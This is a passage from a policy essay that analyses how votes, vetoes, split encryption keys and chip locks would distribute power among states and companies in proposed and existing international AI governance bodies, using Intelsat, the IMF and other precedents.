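The United States therefore stayed in Intelsat after losing its majority and its company's control of operations. A realist can reply that the United States still had far more votes than any other member and had already got the type of satellite it wanted. It had also chosen a joint project partly to win goodwill, which it would have lost by refusing to share control. These are good explanations, but they imply that a strong state may value other things above votes that match its leverage.

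American support for Intelsat weakened when the arrangement became inconvenient. Members had wanted a single global system and had to consult Intelsat before setting up separate international ones, but the Assembly could respond only with recommendations. In 1984 President Reagan declared that separate American systems were required in the national interest, and American regulators began to approve them. The treaty allowed separate systems after consultation, and no vote in Intelsat could have stopped them.

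### Equal votes in Intersputnik

In 1971, the Soviet Union and eight allies founded Intersputnik, a rival to Intelsat. Its founding agreement gave each member one vote on the governing board. According to *Board*, a page on Intersputnik's website, this rule applies whatever a member's share of the capital, and two thirds of those voting can decide if the board is not unanimous. A declassified CIA memorandum predicted that Moscow would still make the major policies, because it alone could build and launch the satellites.

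Intelsat covered all the continents by 1969 and kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for over a decade, while Intersputnik remained small. The United States had better satellites, its allies made most of the world's international calls, and most Soviet long-distance traffic stayed inside the country, so the voting rules probably had little to do with Intelsat's lead. In the 1980s even the Soviet Union discussed joining Intelsat, where it could have invested and had one vote in the Assembly, according to *Soviet Space Cooperation With Intelsat*.

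### Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) proposes that nine founding states hire one or more companies to build AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the chip supply chain. Members would promise not to train any other model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations without the project's permission. The plan leaves out Taiwan to make it easier for China to join later, and leaves out China as a founder because MacAskill presumes that the United States would refuse.

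The United States would invest enough to own 52% of the project, and the other eight founders would together own 15%. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy 23% in stages. The project would reserve the remaining 10% for all countries in good standing, meaning mainly those that don't train large models without permission. These countries would also get cheap access to some of the project's AI. The rest would lose all AI-related trade, a harsher version of the ozone treaty's trade bans.

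Half of the reserved 10% would be split equally among countries and half in proportion to population. If every UN member qualified, Malawi would own about 0.04%. If the project made a profit of $1 trillion in a year, Malawi would receive about $400 million, or roughly $18 per person, without having contributed any compute. But its share would not give it a say, because a country needs a 1% stake for a place on the board of governors. Even India's reserved share, at about 0.9%, would fall short.

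MacAskill describes the note as work in progress on a line of research that he doesn't currently plan to pursue, and he is sure that many of the details are wrong. He concedes that his choice of founders is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population". The nine founders have about 9% of the world's people and would own 67% of the project. He defends this as perhaps the only feasible way to get any meaningful international control over AGI. He therefore accepts the realist's prediction that the United States would refuse a smaller share, but he doesn't claim that it deserves such a large one.

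### What 52% can decide

A simple majority would decide most questions, so the United States, with 52% of the votes, would decide them alone. The other members could not pass or block anything on these questions, even if they all voted together. Raising the American share to 99% would not change this. On the index used earlier for the Security Council, the United States would score 1 and every other member 0.

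Major decisions, such as which company builds the AI, what values it should have, when to deploy it, which countries are in good standing and how to amend the treaty, would follow a stricter rule. In the main part of MacAskill's note, they need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. If all the equity carried votes, the United States would need another 14.7 percentage points of the vote and the support of five of the other eight founders. It could block any major decision alone, since the others would have only 48% of the votes. Any four of the other founders could also block one, because six of the nine must agree. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the core idea of the plan as giving other countries meaningful influence over relatively few decisions.

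The draft treaty at the end of the note gives the other founders less protection. It requires two thirds of the votes for major decisions but leaves out the founders' agreement. The United States could get the 14.7 points it needs from any countries that had bought enough of the 23%, for example two rich Gulf states, and overrule all eight other founders.

It might not even need the Gulf states. Companies that buy equity would get no votes, and the draft doesn't make clear whether their equity still counts towards the total. The reserved 10% raises the same question. The draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, which suggests that non-members would have none. If only voting equity counts, the American share of the votes depends on who owns the rest of the equity.

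| Equity that carries votes | Total points | American share of votes | Extra points needed for two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 100 | 52% | 14.7 |
| All except the reserved 10% | 90 | 57.8% | 8 |
| All except the 23%, if companies buy it | 77 | 67.5% | none |
| All except both | 67 | 77.6% | none |

The United States alone has at least two thirds of the votes whenever 78 or fewer points carry votes. If the reserved 10% carried none, this would happen if companies bought just 12 of the 23 points. The project might even begin this way, because no country would own any of the 23% until it went on sale. Under the draft text, the United States could then choose the AI's values, declare a country out of good standing and amend the treaty without any other country's vote.

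Under the opposite reading, a major decision would need two thirds of all equity, including equity without votes, so the United States would always need 14.7 more points. If companies held the 23% and the reserved 10% carried no votes, only the other founders' 15 points would be left. Any founder with more than a third of a point could then block a decision, including New Zealand, which would have no power under the first reading. Adding the founders' agreement to the treaty text would remove the worst of the problem with the first reading, because the United States would need five other founders however the members counted the shares.

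The other founders might also reasonably ask for more than 15%. In 1964 the United States had little need for European satellite technology, yet its partners still got 39% of the votes. As Forethought points out, the United States now depends on Dutch machines and foreign researchers to develop AI. MacAskill suggests that other countries could threaten to withhold chips or chip-making machines, close their markets or build a rival project. He says many of these threats look unlikely today but thinks that could change if governments believed AGI was close.

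### Switches and divided keys

MacAskill would also give the founders technical ways to restrain the United States. Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut them down. The project would encrypt its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and give each founder a part. At least six of the nine founders would have to cooperate to unlock them.

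The project could encrypt the model and divide the secret key using a scheme that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. In the simplest version, any two people can recover the key, which is a number. Someone draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at that number, then gives each person a different point on the line. Any two points determine the line and therefore the key, but a single point reveals nothing because lines through it can cross the axis anywhere. To require six people out of nine, the scheme replaces the line with the curve of a degree-five polynomial, which takes six points to determine.

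Splitting the model's key among the founders would protect a small founder against American defection better than votes could. New Zealand might have less than 2% of the votes, but its part of the key would count for as much as the American part. If the United States ignored a vote, the other founders could only protest or retaliate. With a split key, the United States could not unlock the model without five of them.

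But the protection has gaps. A data centre normally has to decrypt a model to run it, and whoever controls the building could try to copy it then. The United States has most of the world's compute, so it could run a stolen copy elsewhere. It could also try to disconnect the switches in its own data centres. The note doesn't specify whether one founder could use the switches alone. A government with that power could halt the whole project in a dispute over fees, but if several founders had to agree, they might act too late.

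MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept shared switches. In a footnote in the Effective Altruism Forum version of the note, Forethought offers an alternative in which each founder owns part of the chips and can destroy its share if the others break the agreement. This would constrain the United States less, but a founder with 2% of the chips could do little damage, and it would lose its investment by destroying them. The others would probably believe it would do so only after a very serious breach.

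A founder can use a switch or key to stop a project, but not to choose what the project does. If it wants the AI to have different values, it still needs votes, or something to offer in exchange for them. Countries outside the founding group would get neither device, so Malawi would depend on the founders to protect it. The draft treaty doesn't mention switches or keys, so a government that signed it as written would have to rely on its votes.

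### Seats for companies

Intelsat let a private company, Comsat, vote in an international body, but Comsat held the American seat. The 1964 agreement allowed each government to name a public or private body to hold its shares, and left the relationship between the two to domestic law. A 1962 American law gave the president power to supervise Comsat's dealings with foreign governments.

The International Labour Organization gives business votes of its own. Since 1919 each member state has sent four delegates to its main conference, two from the government, one representing employers and one representing workers, and each can vote independently. Employers have a quarter of the votes. A new labour convention needs two thirds of the votes cast, so if everyone votes, employers must win over some other delegates to block it. They can also obstruct in other ways. In 2012, in a dispute over the right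 to strike, they refused to agree on a list of cases for the committee that examines whether states apply the conventions, and the committee examined none that year. But conventions bind only the states that ratify them, and the employers' delegates represent business in general. A vote for Google on whether to close a Google data centre would give the company much more control over its own regulation.

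Ian Bremmer, who runs a political-risk consultancy, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, argued in *The AI Power Paradox* (2023) that technology firms should have seats. They said that these firms already exercise a kind of sovereignty over the digital world, and that governments cannot write workable AI rules without them. Their proposal would still leave states with the final say. Suleyman was then running another AI company, so he had an interest in the conclusion.

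A realist should give companies votes only if they have leverage of their own that their home governments cannot simply take over. AT&T is a good test because it owned most of the American telephone network, had done some of the most important satellite research and told regulators in 1960 that it planned a global system. But the government controlled the rockets, and Congress gave the task to Comsat. The government also pressed AT&T to tell its European partners that it would prefer satellites to new cables where either was practicable. AT&T and the other carriers had enough leverage to get half of Comsat's shares and six of its directors, but AT&T did not get its own seat in Intelsat.

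AI companies are stronger than AT&T was in one respect, because they own most of the computers needed to build advanced models and employ most of the people who can build them. A government that seized a data centre might struggle to run it if the engineers left. Still, a company can't easily move its data centres abroad, and governments can stop it from trading, as the Dutch government did when, under American pressure, it kept ASML from selling its best chipmaking machines to China.

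Companies seem to have more leverage over foreign governments. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite service to Russian-occupied Crimea, where Ukraine wanted to attack the Russian fleet. Ukraine could not force him to. The American government might have been able to, but it did not try. This kind of leverage lasts only as long as the company's home government does not intervene.

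Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes to leave AGI with companies and let people and governments around the world buy shares in them. Foreigners would then get votes inside the company instead of in an international body. Even with broad ownership, a small group could hold most of the votes, because Bostrom suggests that some shares might carry one vote, others ten and others a thousand. If these classes made up 90%, 9% and 1% of the shares, the 1% would carry about 85% of the votes, and the 90% open to everyone would carry less than 8%. Bostrom uses these votes per share only as an illustration, and he would prefer both profits and votes to be widely spread.

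Votes by wealth also leave poor countries with very little influence, as Bostrom admits. But he compares this with a project owned by the United States, which he treats as a realistic alternative and which would exclude about 96% of the world's population. He uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. Share ownership worldwide scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, while an American project owned equally by all Americans would score about 0.96. Open investment is less unequal on this measure, although a project with one vote per person would score 0.

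Bostrom's model depends on the host government's restraint, because the company could not protect itself from that government. The government could still regulate the company or shut down development it considered unsafe, but Bostrom wants it to promise not to nationalise the company or force out foreign shareholders. He would place some data centres abroad so that other governments could seize them if the host broke its promises.

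On this evidence, a company's vote would usually strengthen its home state. If American companies bought the whole 23% in MacAskill's plan, received votes and followed their government's wishes, the American side would have 75% of the votes. An AI body would still need information from the companies, but it could get it by giving them non-voting seats and requiring them to disclose what they know.

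### When votes lag behind power

The 52% vote share in MacAskill's proposal would last until the members agreed on permanent terms, no later than five years after AGI or 2045, whichever came first. The International Monetary Fund shows what can happen when voting weights change too slowly. Its votes depend mainly on each member's financial quota. The United States has about 16.5% of the votes, enough to block any decision that needs 85%, including a change in quotas. China has about 6%, although its economy makes up roughly 17% of world output.

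In 2010 IMF members agreed to shift about 6% of the quotas towards emerging economies, but the US Congress did not approve this until December 2015. By then China had joined Brazil, Russia, India and South Africa in creating a development bank and a reserve fund. It had also led the founding of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where it has over a quarter of the votes and a veto over the most important decisions. The delay gave China a good reason to build institutions in which its votes counted for more, though it stayed in the IMF and might have wanted its own bank in any case.

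This problem could be worse for an AGI project. In the 1960s the United States expected to lose its lead in satellites, so it gave up little by promising to renegotiate. If AGI made the United States much stronger, it would need its partners less by the time of the talks, and Forethought accepts that it may then be less willing to make the same trade. China would have even less reason to wait for better terms than it had at the IMF. Under MacAskill's plan, China could buy the entire 23% and still lose every ordinary vote to the United States.

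## A draft AI treaty with two seats at the top

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group. It would give the United States and China equal seats, each with a veto. Scher and colleagues assume that a ban on superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every mental task) cannot work unless both countries lead it, whereas MacAskill's plan starts without China. They fear that superintelligence would cause human extinction if companies built it with today's methods, so their treaty would stop work towards it everywhere, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to build it safely.

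An Executive Council runs the agreement, and at first its only members are the United States and China. It sets policy, adopts the budget and appoints a Director-General, who heads a technical body that does the daily work. The Council can act only by consensus, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions. The notes to the draft compare the Council to the International Atomic Energy Agency's Board of Governors, but that Board has 35 members and decides most questions by majority. The notes also cite the Soviet-American missile treaties, which are a closer precedent because the two governments checked each other directly.

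### What the two seats control

The draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. That limit is a thousandth of MacAskill's and about a twentieth of the training compute Belfield gives for GPT-4. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, whichever member state it is in. Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing power, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must keep the chips in a declared and monitored facility. Members also track new chips from the factory onwards and restrict research that would make training cheaper or chips faster.

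| Decision | Who takes it | If the United States or China objects |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency change to a training limit | Director-General | It lapses after 30 days |
| Lasting change to a training limit | Technical body, subject to the Council | The old limit stays |
| Training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors | The run does not start |
| Surprise inspection of a suspected site | Council | The inspection does not happen |
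| Sale of AI chipmaking machines between members | Council | The sale does not happen |
| Amendment to the treaty | Council | The text stays the same |
| Attack on a suspected superintelligence project | Any member state | The attack can still go ahead |

None of the draft's fifteen articles sets out how a state joins, but states would have strong reasons to join. Only members may make AI chips or run large groups of them, and non-members normally could not buy the chips or the machines that make them. Non-members could also face sanctions and, if they seemed to be building superintelligence, an attack. Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition led by the two powers could bring in nearly every other state. Many of those states would face the kind of choice between two bad options that Gruber described.

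Ordinary members have little say under the draft. They can request inspections, propose amendments that the Council may ignore, and attend a review conference every three years. The Council may invite some of them to join its debates. Each member also sends a representative to the division that defines restricted research, but the draft gives no voting rule for it, and either Council member can veto the result. The two Council members can amend the treaty for everyone without any other state ratifying the change. Their countries hold about a fifth of the world's people, so the design satisfies neither version of egalitarian seating.

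Scher and colleagues make an openly realist case for this structure. They want decision-making power to reflect "the underlying geopolitical realities", and they think the United States and China are the two states whose participation matters most. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both paused but nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

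The United States and China have equal votes on the Council, although the United States has about seven times as much compute. In the worked bargain, the danger of extinction could explain this equality. If both blocs were certain that a race would kill everyone, both fallbacks would be 0 and the split would be 50/50. If they put the chance at 10%, the fallbacks would fall only to 36 and 9, and bloc A would still get 63.5. The United States would therefore have to be very worried about extinction to accept equality for this reason alone. Malawi's fallback would also be 0 if extinction were certain, but the two powers don't need Malawi's consent to stop their own training runs.

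Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, and that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. They accept that the United States would give up its lead in AI under the treaty. They expect leaders who come to understand the danger to change their minds, and they suggest smaller steps in the meantime, such as secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs.

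### When one of the two objects

Suppose the Director-General learns of a way to train models with less computation and lowers the upper limit from 10²⁴ to 10²³ operations. The change takes effect immediately if waiting would create a security risk. If China objects, the new limit probably still applies for thirty days, although another clause, which doesn't mention emergencies, gives each Council member a veto over the technical body's decisions. After thirty days, the limit returns to 10²⁴ unless both members approve the change. The draft leaves open whether the Director-General could then declare a second emergency. China probably could not dismiss the Director-General on its own, but it could refuse a second term.

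The old limit provides less safety as AI development becomes more efficient. The draft's notes cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If this continued for two years, a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what now takes nine times as many. The treaty restricts research partly to prevent this, but its drafters expect that some progress might continue anyway. China's veto could therefore weaken the limit in practice, even though the number would stay the same.

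The United States would have another way to get the stricter limit. Its inspectors could refuse to approve any run between 10²³ and 10²⁴ operations, in China or anywhere else, and Chinese inspectors could do the same to American runs. Above 10²² operations, the more cautious government could block a run whatever the Council decided. This is a strength of the design, because either power can stop a dangerous run before it starts, whereas a Security Council veto normally protects the state that wants to keep doing something. But either power could also obstruct a rival's harmless work. The technical body can exempt safe uses such as medical AI, but each Council member can veto the exemptions.

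### A suspected breach by one of the two

Suppose Chinese satellites find an undeclared building in Nevada that gives off as much heat as a large data centre. China asks for an explanation, and the United States has five days to respond. If China is not satisfied, it can ask the Council for a surprise inspection. The United States would have to open the site within 24 hours of the Council's order. But the order needs American consent, and the draft has no rule that a member must abstain in its own case. The United States could also block the Council from finding a breach, and so from ordering the country to surrender chips.

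The inspection procedure draws on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reverses its rule for deciding whether an inspection goes ahead. Under that convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision. No state has requested such an inspection, so nobody knows how well the rule would work against a great power. The convention's rule would still suit the AI treaty better, because a state hiding a data centre could not veto the search for it.

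China could still act without the Council. The technical body must share everything it learns with both powers, and members must offer asylum to whistleblowers. China could also impose sanctions. As a last resort, the draft allows any member with credible evidence to sabotage the project, seize its chips or bomb the site. The attacker must publish its reasons and stop once the danger has passed, and the other members promise not to retaliate. The Council reviews the attack afterwards, but China could block a finding against itself.

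The vetoes can therefore stop an inspection but not an air strike. Scher and colleagues argue that openly stating the right to attack makes deterrence clearer, and a government that expected to be bombed might well agree to an inspection. But a Chinese strike on Nevada could start a nuclear war, and Washington seems unlikely to keep a promise not to retaliate. China would also have more reason to strike on weak evidence if it could not get inspectors into the building. Malawi would have the same legal right as China to act, but no means of using it against either power.

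### Leverage without a seat

The draft leaves out several states that should have a seat by the realist's own standard. The Netherlands has ASML, Taiwan has TSMC, and two or three companies, the largest of them South Korean, dominate the fast memory that AI chips need. The treaty depends on all these states to track chips and refuse sales to non-members.

The treaty would also require more of the states that supply AI chips and chipmaking machines than of most others. ASML could not sell a machine for making AI chips to a factory in South Korea unless Washington and Beijing both agreed. The Council could limit the world's yearly production of AI chips, and the research restrictions would cover work on better ways of making them, which is much of what ASML and TSMC do.

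Taiwan's position would be especially difficult. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could follow the treaty without joining, as it does with the Non-Proliferation Treaty by accepting nuclear inspections under an agreement with the United States and the IAEA. But the draft reserves AI chipmaking for members and sets a presumption against selling chipmaking machines to anyone else. Taken literally, these rules would cut off the world's most important chipmaker. A side agreement could exempt Taiwan, but China, which claims the island, would probably have a veto over it.

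A realist could reply that these states' leverage partly belongs to the United States. Taiwan relies on American military support, ASML's machines contain American parts, and the Dutch government has already restricted sales to China under American pressure. This is a reasonable point about refusing to sell to China, but it is less clear that Washington could, or would want to, make the Netherlands accept a Chinese veto over sales to South Korea.

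The drafters would probably defend having two seats on grounds of speed, since they argue that the agreement can adapt most easily if few parties have to approve changes. Suppose each Council member has an 80% chance of accepting a change, independently of the others. Two members would both accept it 64% of the time, but five would all accept it only 33% of the time. A slow Council could be dangerous when training methods are improving quickly.

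But the Director-General's emergency powers allow quick action for the first thirty days, however many members the Council has. A seat also need not carry a veto over everything. The Netherlands and South Korea could have a veto only over sales of chipmaking machines and limits on chip production, where decisions are seldom urgent. This would match their leverage more closely without slowing down decisions on training.

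Scher and colleagues leave room for a larger Council, let the parties bargain over seats, and expect that states with "specific leverage over AI development" may join. The Netherlands would be wise to bargain for a seat before signing, because either founding member could later refuse to add it. A state that leaves the treaty must give twelve months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment, so the Netherlands would lose much of its leverage by leaving, as bloc A lost leverage when it scrapped data centres.

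A third country that joined the Council might still not be equal to the United States and China. The articles on training approvals and independent verification give powers to those two countries by name, not to Council members in general. The new member would get a veto but would not automatically be able to refuse a training run.

### Seats in two other plans

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional AI safety treaty with no two-country council. The treaty would require strict oversight of AI development above a compute threshold. An international network of national AI safety institutes would supervise audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. A state's influence would therefore depend partly on having a competent institute. It would also matter whether one institute could order a pause alone, since requiring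 consensus would let any institute block a pause.

An existing network of this kind would seat a very different group from the two-power draft. In 2024 Belfield listed its members as ten countries, including Japan and South Korea, and the European Union's AI Office. The Netherlands shared the European seat. China and Taiwan were absent, although China had promised to set up an institute. Such a network would include more of the chip supply chain but leave out China, one of the two states most able to undermine a pause.

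Belfield would start with much the same group. His proposed inspection agency could grow out of cooperation between allies. He also proposes an American-led project with allies and companies to train the largest models, which would leave agreements with adversaries until its last phase. If the agency copied the IAEA's Board, the Netherlands and South Korea would have a good chance of a seat. They would have influence even without one, since his ban on chip sales to states that broke the rules would work only if they took part.

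### Rules built into chips

A treaty can require a strong state to give up its data centres when it leaves, but the other members may be unable to enforce this. The notes to the two-power draft therefore suggest stronger measures, including switches that let each power permanently disable the other's chips, and chips that stop working unless several states keep renewing their licences.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes how such chips might work. A tamper-proof case would hold the AI chip and a second processor that checks what the chip is doing. The second processor could block forbidden work, such as training above an agreed limit, and attempts to open the case would erase its secret keys. States could change the rules through software updates digitally signed by the required governments. Each update would expire after perhaps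 three months, and the chip would then stop working unless it received a new one. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that without expiry, an operator could refuse to install a stricter rule.

This would weaken the realist's claim that an agreement holds only as long as its strongest members want to stay. A government that changed its mind would still have data centres full of chips that operated under the old rules. Petrie and colleagues argue that even the most powerful states could not easily abandon such an agreement alone. But they acknowledge that a state able to make chips could leave gradually by producing new ones without the locks. The rules would only delay its departure, giving the others time to respond.

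The delay would depend partly on the states without Council seats. No country can yet make the most advanced chips alone, so an American government that wanted unlocked chips would normally need Dutch machines and probably Taiwanese factories. If those suppliers refused, replacing them might take years. China could start sooner with its own, weaker chips. Locked hardware therefore gives the other members another reason to offer the Netherlands a seat, because they would need its help to stop a great power from leaving.

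The locks do not solve the problem of getting strong states to join, and may make it harder. A state that knows it cannot leave quickly has more reason to insist on a veto before it signs. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a companion paper, expects major states to insist on one, because a majority that controlled the updates could slow down the type of chip that one country used most. It favours a system in which a few major states or blocs must all sign each new rule. Smaller states could share one signature as a bloc, which would give Malawi a part in a veto. But each extra signature required makes it harder to tighten the rules, since the government most willing to take risks can block stricter rules that all the others want.

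The expiry date raises another problem if the United States and China are the only signers. If they disagree about a new rule, all the locked chips will stop unless someone extends the old one. If one signature is enough for an extension, either government could agree to a stricter rule and then secretly extend the old one for some of its own data centres. If an extension needs both signatures, either government could shut down every locked chip in the world, and the United States would lose far more computing power than China. Designing the chips to keep running small or approved tasks would make the threat less severe, but China would still gain leverage it does not have today.

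*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* also estimates when a state would do better by breaking out of an agreement. It assigns a value of 1 to staying in and 0 to either losing the race or a catastrophe. If winning is worth 1.5 and an uncontrolled race has a 10% chance of catastrophe, breaking out is worth 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35 times the state's chance of winning. The state should therefore stay unless that chance is above about 74%. Inspections could keep the chance near 50%, because rivals could start racing as soon as they detected a breach. Locks on the chips might raise it, since a state that secretly learned to break them could unlock its own chips while its rivals' chips remained restricted. According to the paper, an agreement based on inspections would therefore probably be more stable.

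The calculation treats the two sides as equals, but the United States has far more compute. If its chance of winning were 80%, breaking out would be worth 1.08 and it would leave. Better terms, including a better seat, could keep it in by raising the value of staying above 1.08. It would also stay, even on the original terms, if it came to believe the chance of catastrophe was above about 17%.

None of this hardware is ready. Scher and colleagues expect that secure versions would take another two to five years to develop, so their treaty would at first rely on inspectors inside the data centres.

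## The AI bodies and talks of 2026

No government has proposed anything as strict as the two-power treaty. In 2026, governments and companies made arrangements ranging from a United Nations forum for 193 states to private talks between two, but none gives anyone the power to order a data centre to close.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | What it does | What it can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts, serving as individuals | Publishes reports | Nothing |
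| UN Global Dialogue | All 193 member states, with companies and other groups | Holds discussions | Nothing |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 signatory states, including China and Russia | Plans work on standards and access to AI | No enforcement powers announced |
| Pax Silica | 24 signatories, led by the United States | Coordinates supply chains | Nothing under its declaration |
| US-China dialogue | Two governments | Holds talks and shares news of incidents | Whatever both choose to carry out |
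| White House accord | The American president and six companies | Promises internal controls and outside audits | Nothing in law |
| AI for Good commission | About 44 political leaders, UN officials and executives | Promotes access to AI | Nothing |

### A seat for every state at the United Nations

The General Assembly created both the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The panel's 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates and serve three-year terms. They serve in a personal capacity, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*, so an American member does not represent the US government. The United States and China each have two members, or 5% of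 the panel, although together they have about 82% of the world's AI compute.

The Assembly approved the members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, told the Assembly that "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate", according to the Associated Press's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). She said her government would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and objected that the members had not been selected transparently.

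This case does not fit well with the realist premise about formal weight. The panel cannot dictate anything, so the United States was in no danger of losing a vote that mattered, and Lovelace objected to the UN having any role, not to the number of American seats. A realist can reply that Washington may have worried that a body describing the dangers of AI today could help justify rules later, but that worry would give a state reason to oppose the panel under any seating plan.

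The panel's first report found that the United States has about 75% and China about 15% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend any policies because they thought this would politicise its evidence. If states ever agreed to weight votes by compute, they would need a body that both Washington and Beijing trusted to measure it. The panel is a possible candidate, though the American vote against the panel makes it a weaker one.

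The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the delegates that it "gives every country a seat at the table". The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency that helped organise the meeting, justified this in *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) by arguing that countries with advanced AI industries have shaped most of the existing rules, while the countries most exposed to the consequences have had the least say.

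Guterres went further in Shanghai ten days later. He argued that all of humanity must shape a technology that will shape its future, and that a handful of countries or companies cannot govern it. "Every nation needs a seat at the table," he concluded, as quoted in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). His argument is about people, but one seat per state gives people very unequal shares of a vote, as the comparison of India with Tuvalu showed. He would need a further reason to prefer it to weighting by population. This hardly matters in the Dialogue, where a state with more people or more chips can speak for longer but cannot outvote anyone on a binding rule.

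The Dialogue's mandate is to exchange experience and build common approaches. The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke in favour of rapid adoption and economic growth. A powerful state thus joined a forum of equals five months after voting against the panel that advises the Dialogue. This is weak evidence against the realist view, because attending committed the United States to nothing.

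Asked how the UN could give poorer countries real power over AI rules, Annalena Baerbock, the president of the UN General Assembly, answered that agreement among 193 states is "almost impossible". *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy head, said binding global frameworks are essentially out of reach in the present political climate. Rein Tammsaar, the Dialogue's Estonian co-chair, hoped that Geneva would be AI's "San Francisco moment". In San Francisco in 1945, smaller states accepted unequal seats in return for a Security Council that could give orders, whereas the Dialogue in Geneva gave them equal seats but has no power to give orders.

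It is also unclear whether a majority of states would use equal votes as the realist fears. A hundred states could vote to close a data centre in Texas, but they might prefer to vote for cheap access to it. Before the Dialogue, organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help with infrastructure, skills and access to AI. Most other groups put safety first. Chatham House likewise finds that many developing countries care more about getting chips, data and computing power than about regulating them.

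That might not reassure the US government. The deep seabed treaty lost the support of industrial countries in 1982 partly because it would have forced companies to sell their technology, and an AI body whose members had equal votes could come to make similar demands. But the drafters could guard against this as easily by limiting the body to safety rules as by giving the United States more votes.

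### The organisation in Shanghai

China has founded a separate body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, 10 African countries and 12 Asian countries, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. Eight more countries signed at the end of July, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The agreement had 38 signatories by November, but the United States has not signed it.

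The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization plans mostly technical work. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of mainly former Soviet states, lists harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source software. The agreement covers only civilian AI, according to Mail.ru's *Казахстан стал учредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества по искусственному интеллекту*, a Russian report on Kazakhstan's decision to join. None of this would require a member to shut down a training run or let inspectors into a data centre.

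The voting rule has received almost no attention. At the signing, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) described the organisation's aims, principles and Shanghai headquarters, but gave no voting rule, formula for members' contributions or list of special rights for China. Russia's foreign ministry has since published the agreement, according to Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*. The official accounts use the phrases "extensive consultation" and "joint contribution", which don't establish whether Laos has the same vote as China.

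The voting rule would make a large difference to the signatories' formal power. With a simple majority and one vote per signatory, each of the 38 would have about 2.6% of the voting power. If votes were allocated by compute, China would probably decide everything alone. It has about 10% of the world's AI compute, while all countries other than the United States and China together have about 18%, and much of that belongs to countries that have not signed. China's position would be much like that of the United States in MacAskill's proposed AGI project.

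China has other advantages under any voting rule. It proposed the organisation, hosts its headquarters and acts as depositary, so other governments notify Beijing when they accept the agreement. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, making China the first signatory to do so, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said China would keep working to get the organisation running and would concentrate on practical help for developing countries (Cao and Sun, 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*). Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month (Vesti.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*). A state that drafts an organisation's early programmes and provides its building can shape it a good deal before anyone votes, much as Steinberg found with drafts and agendas in world trade.

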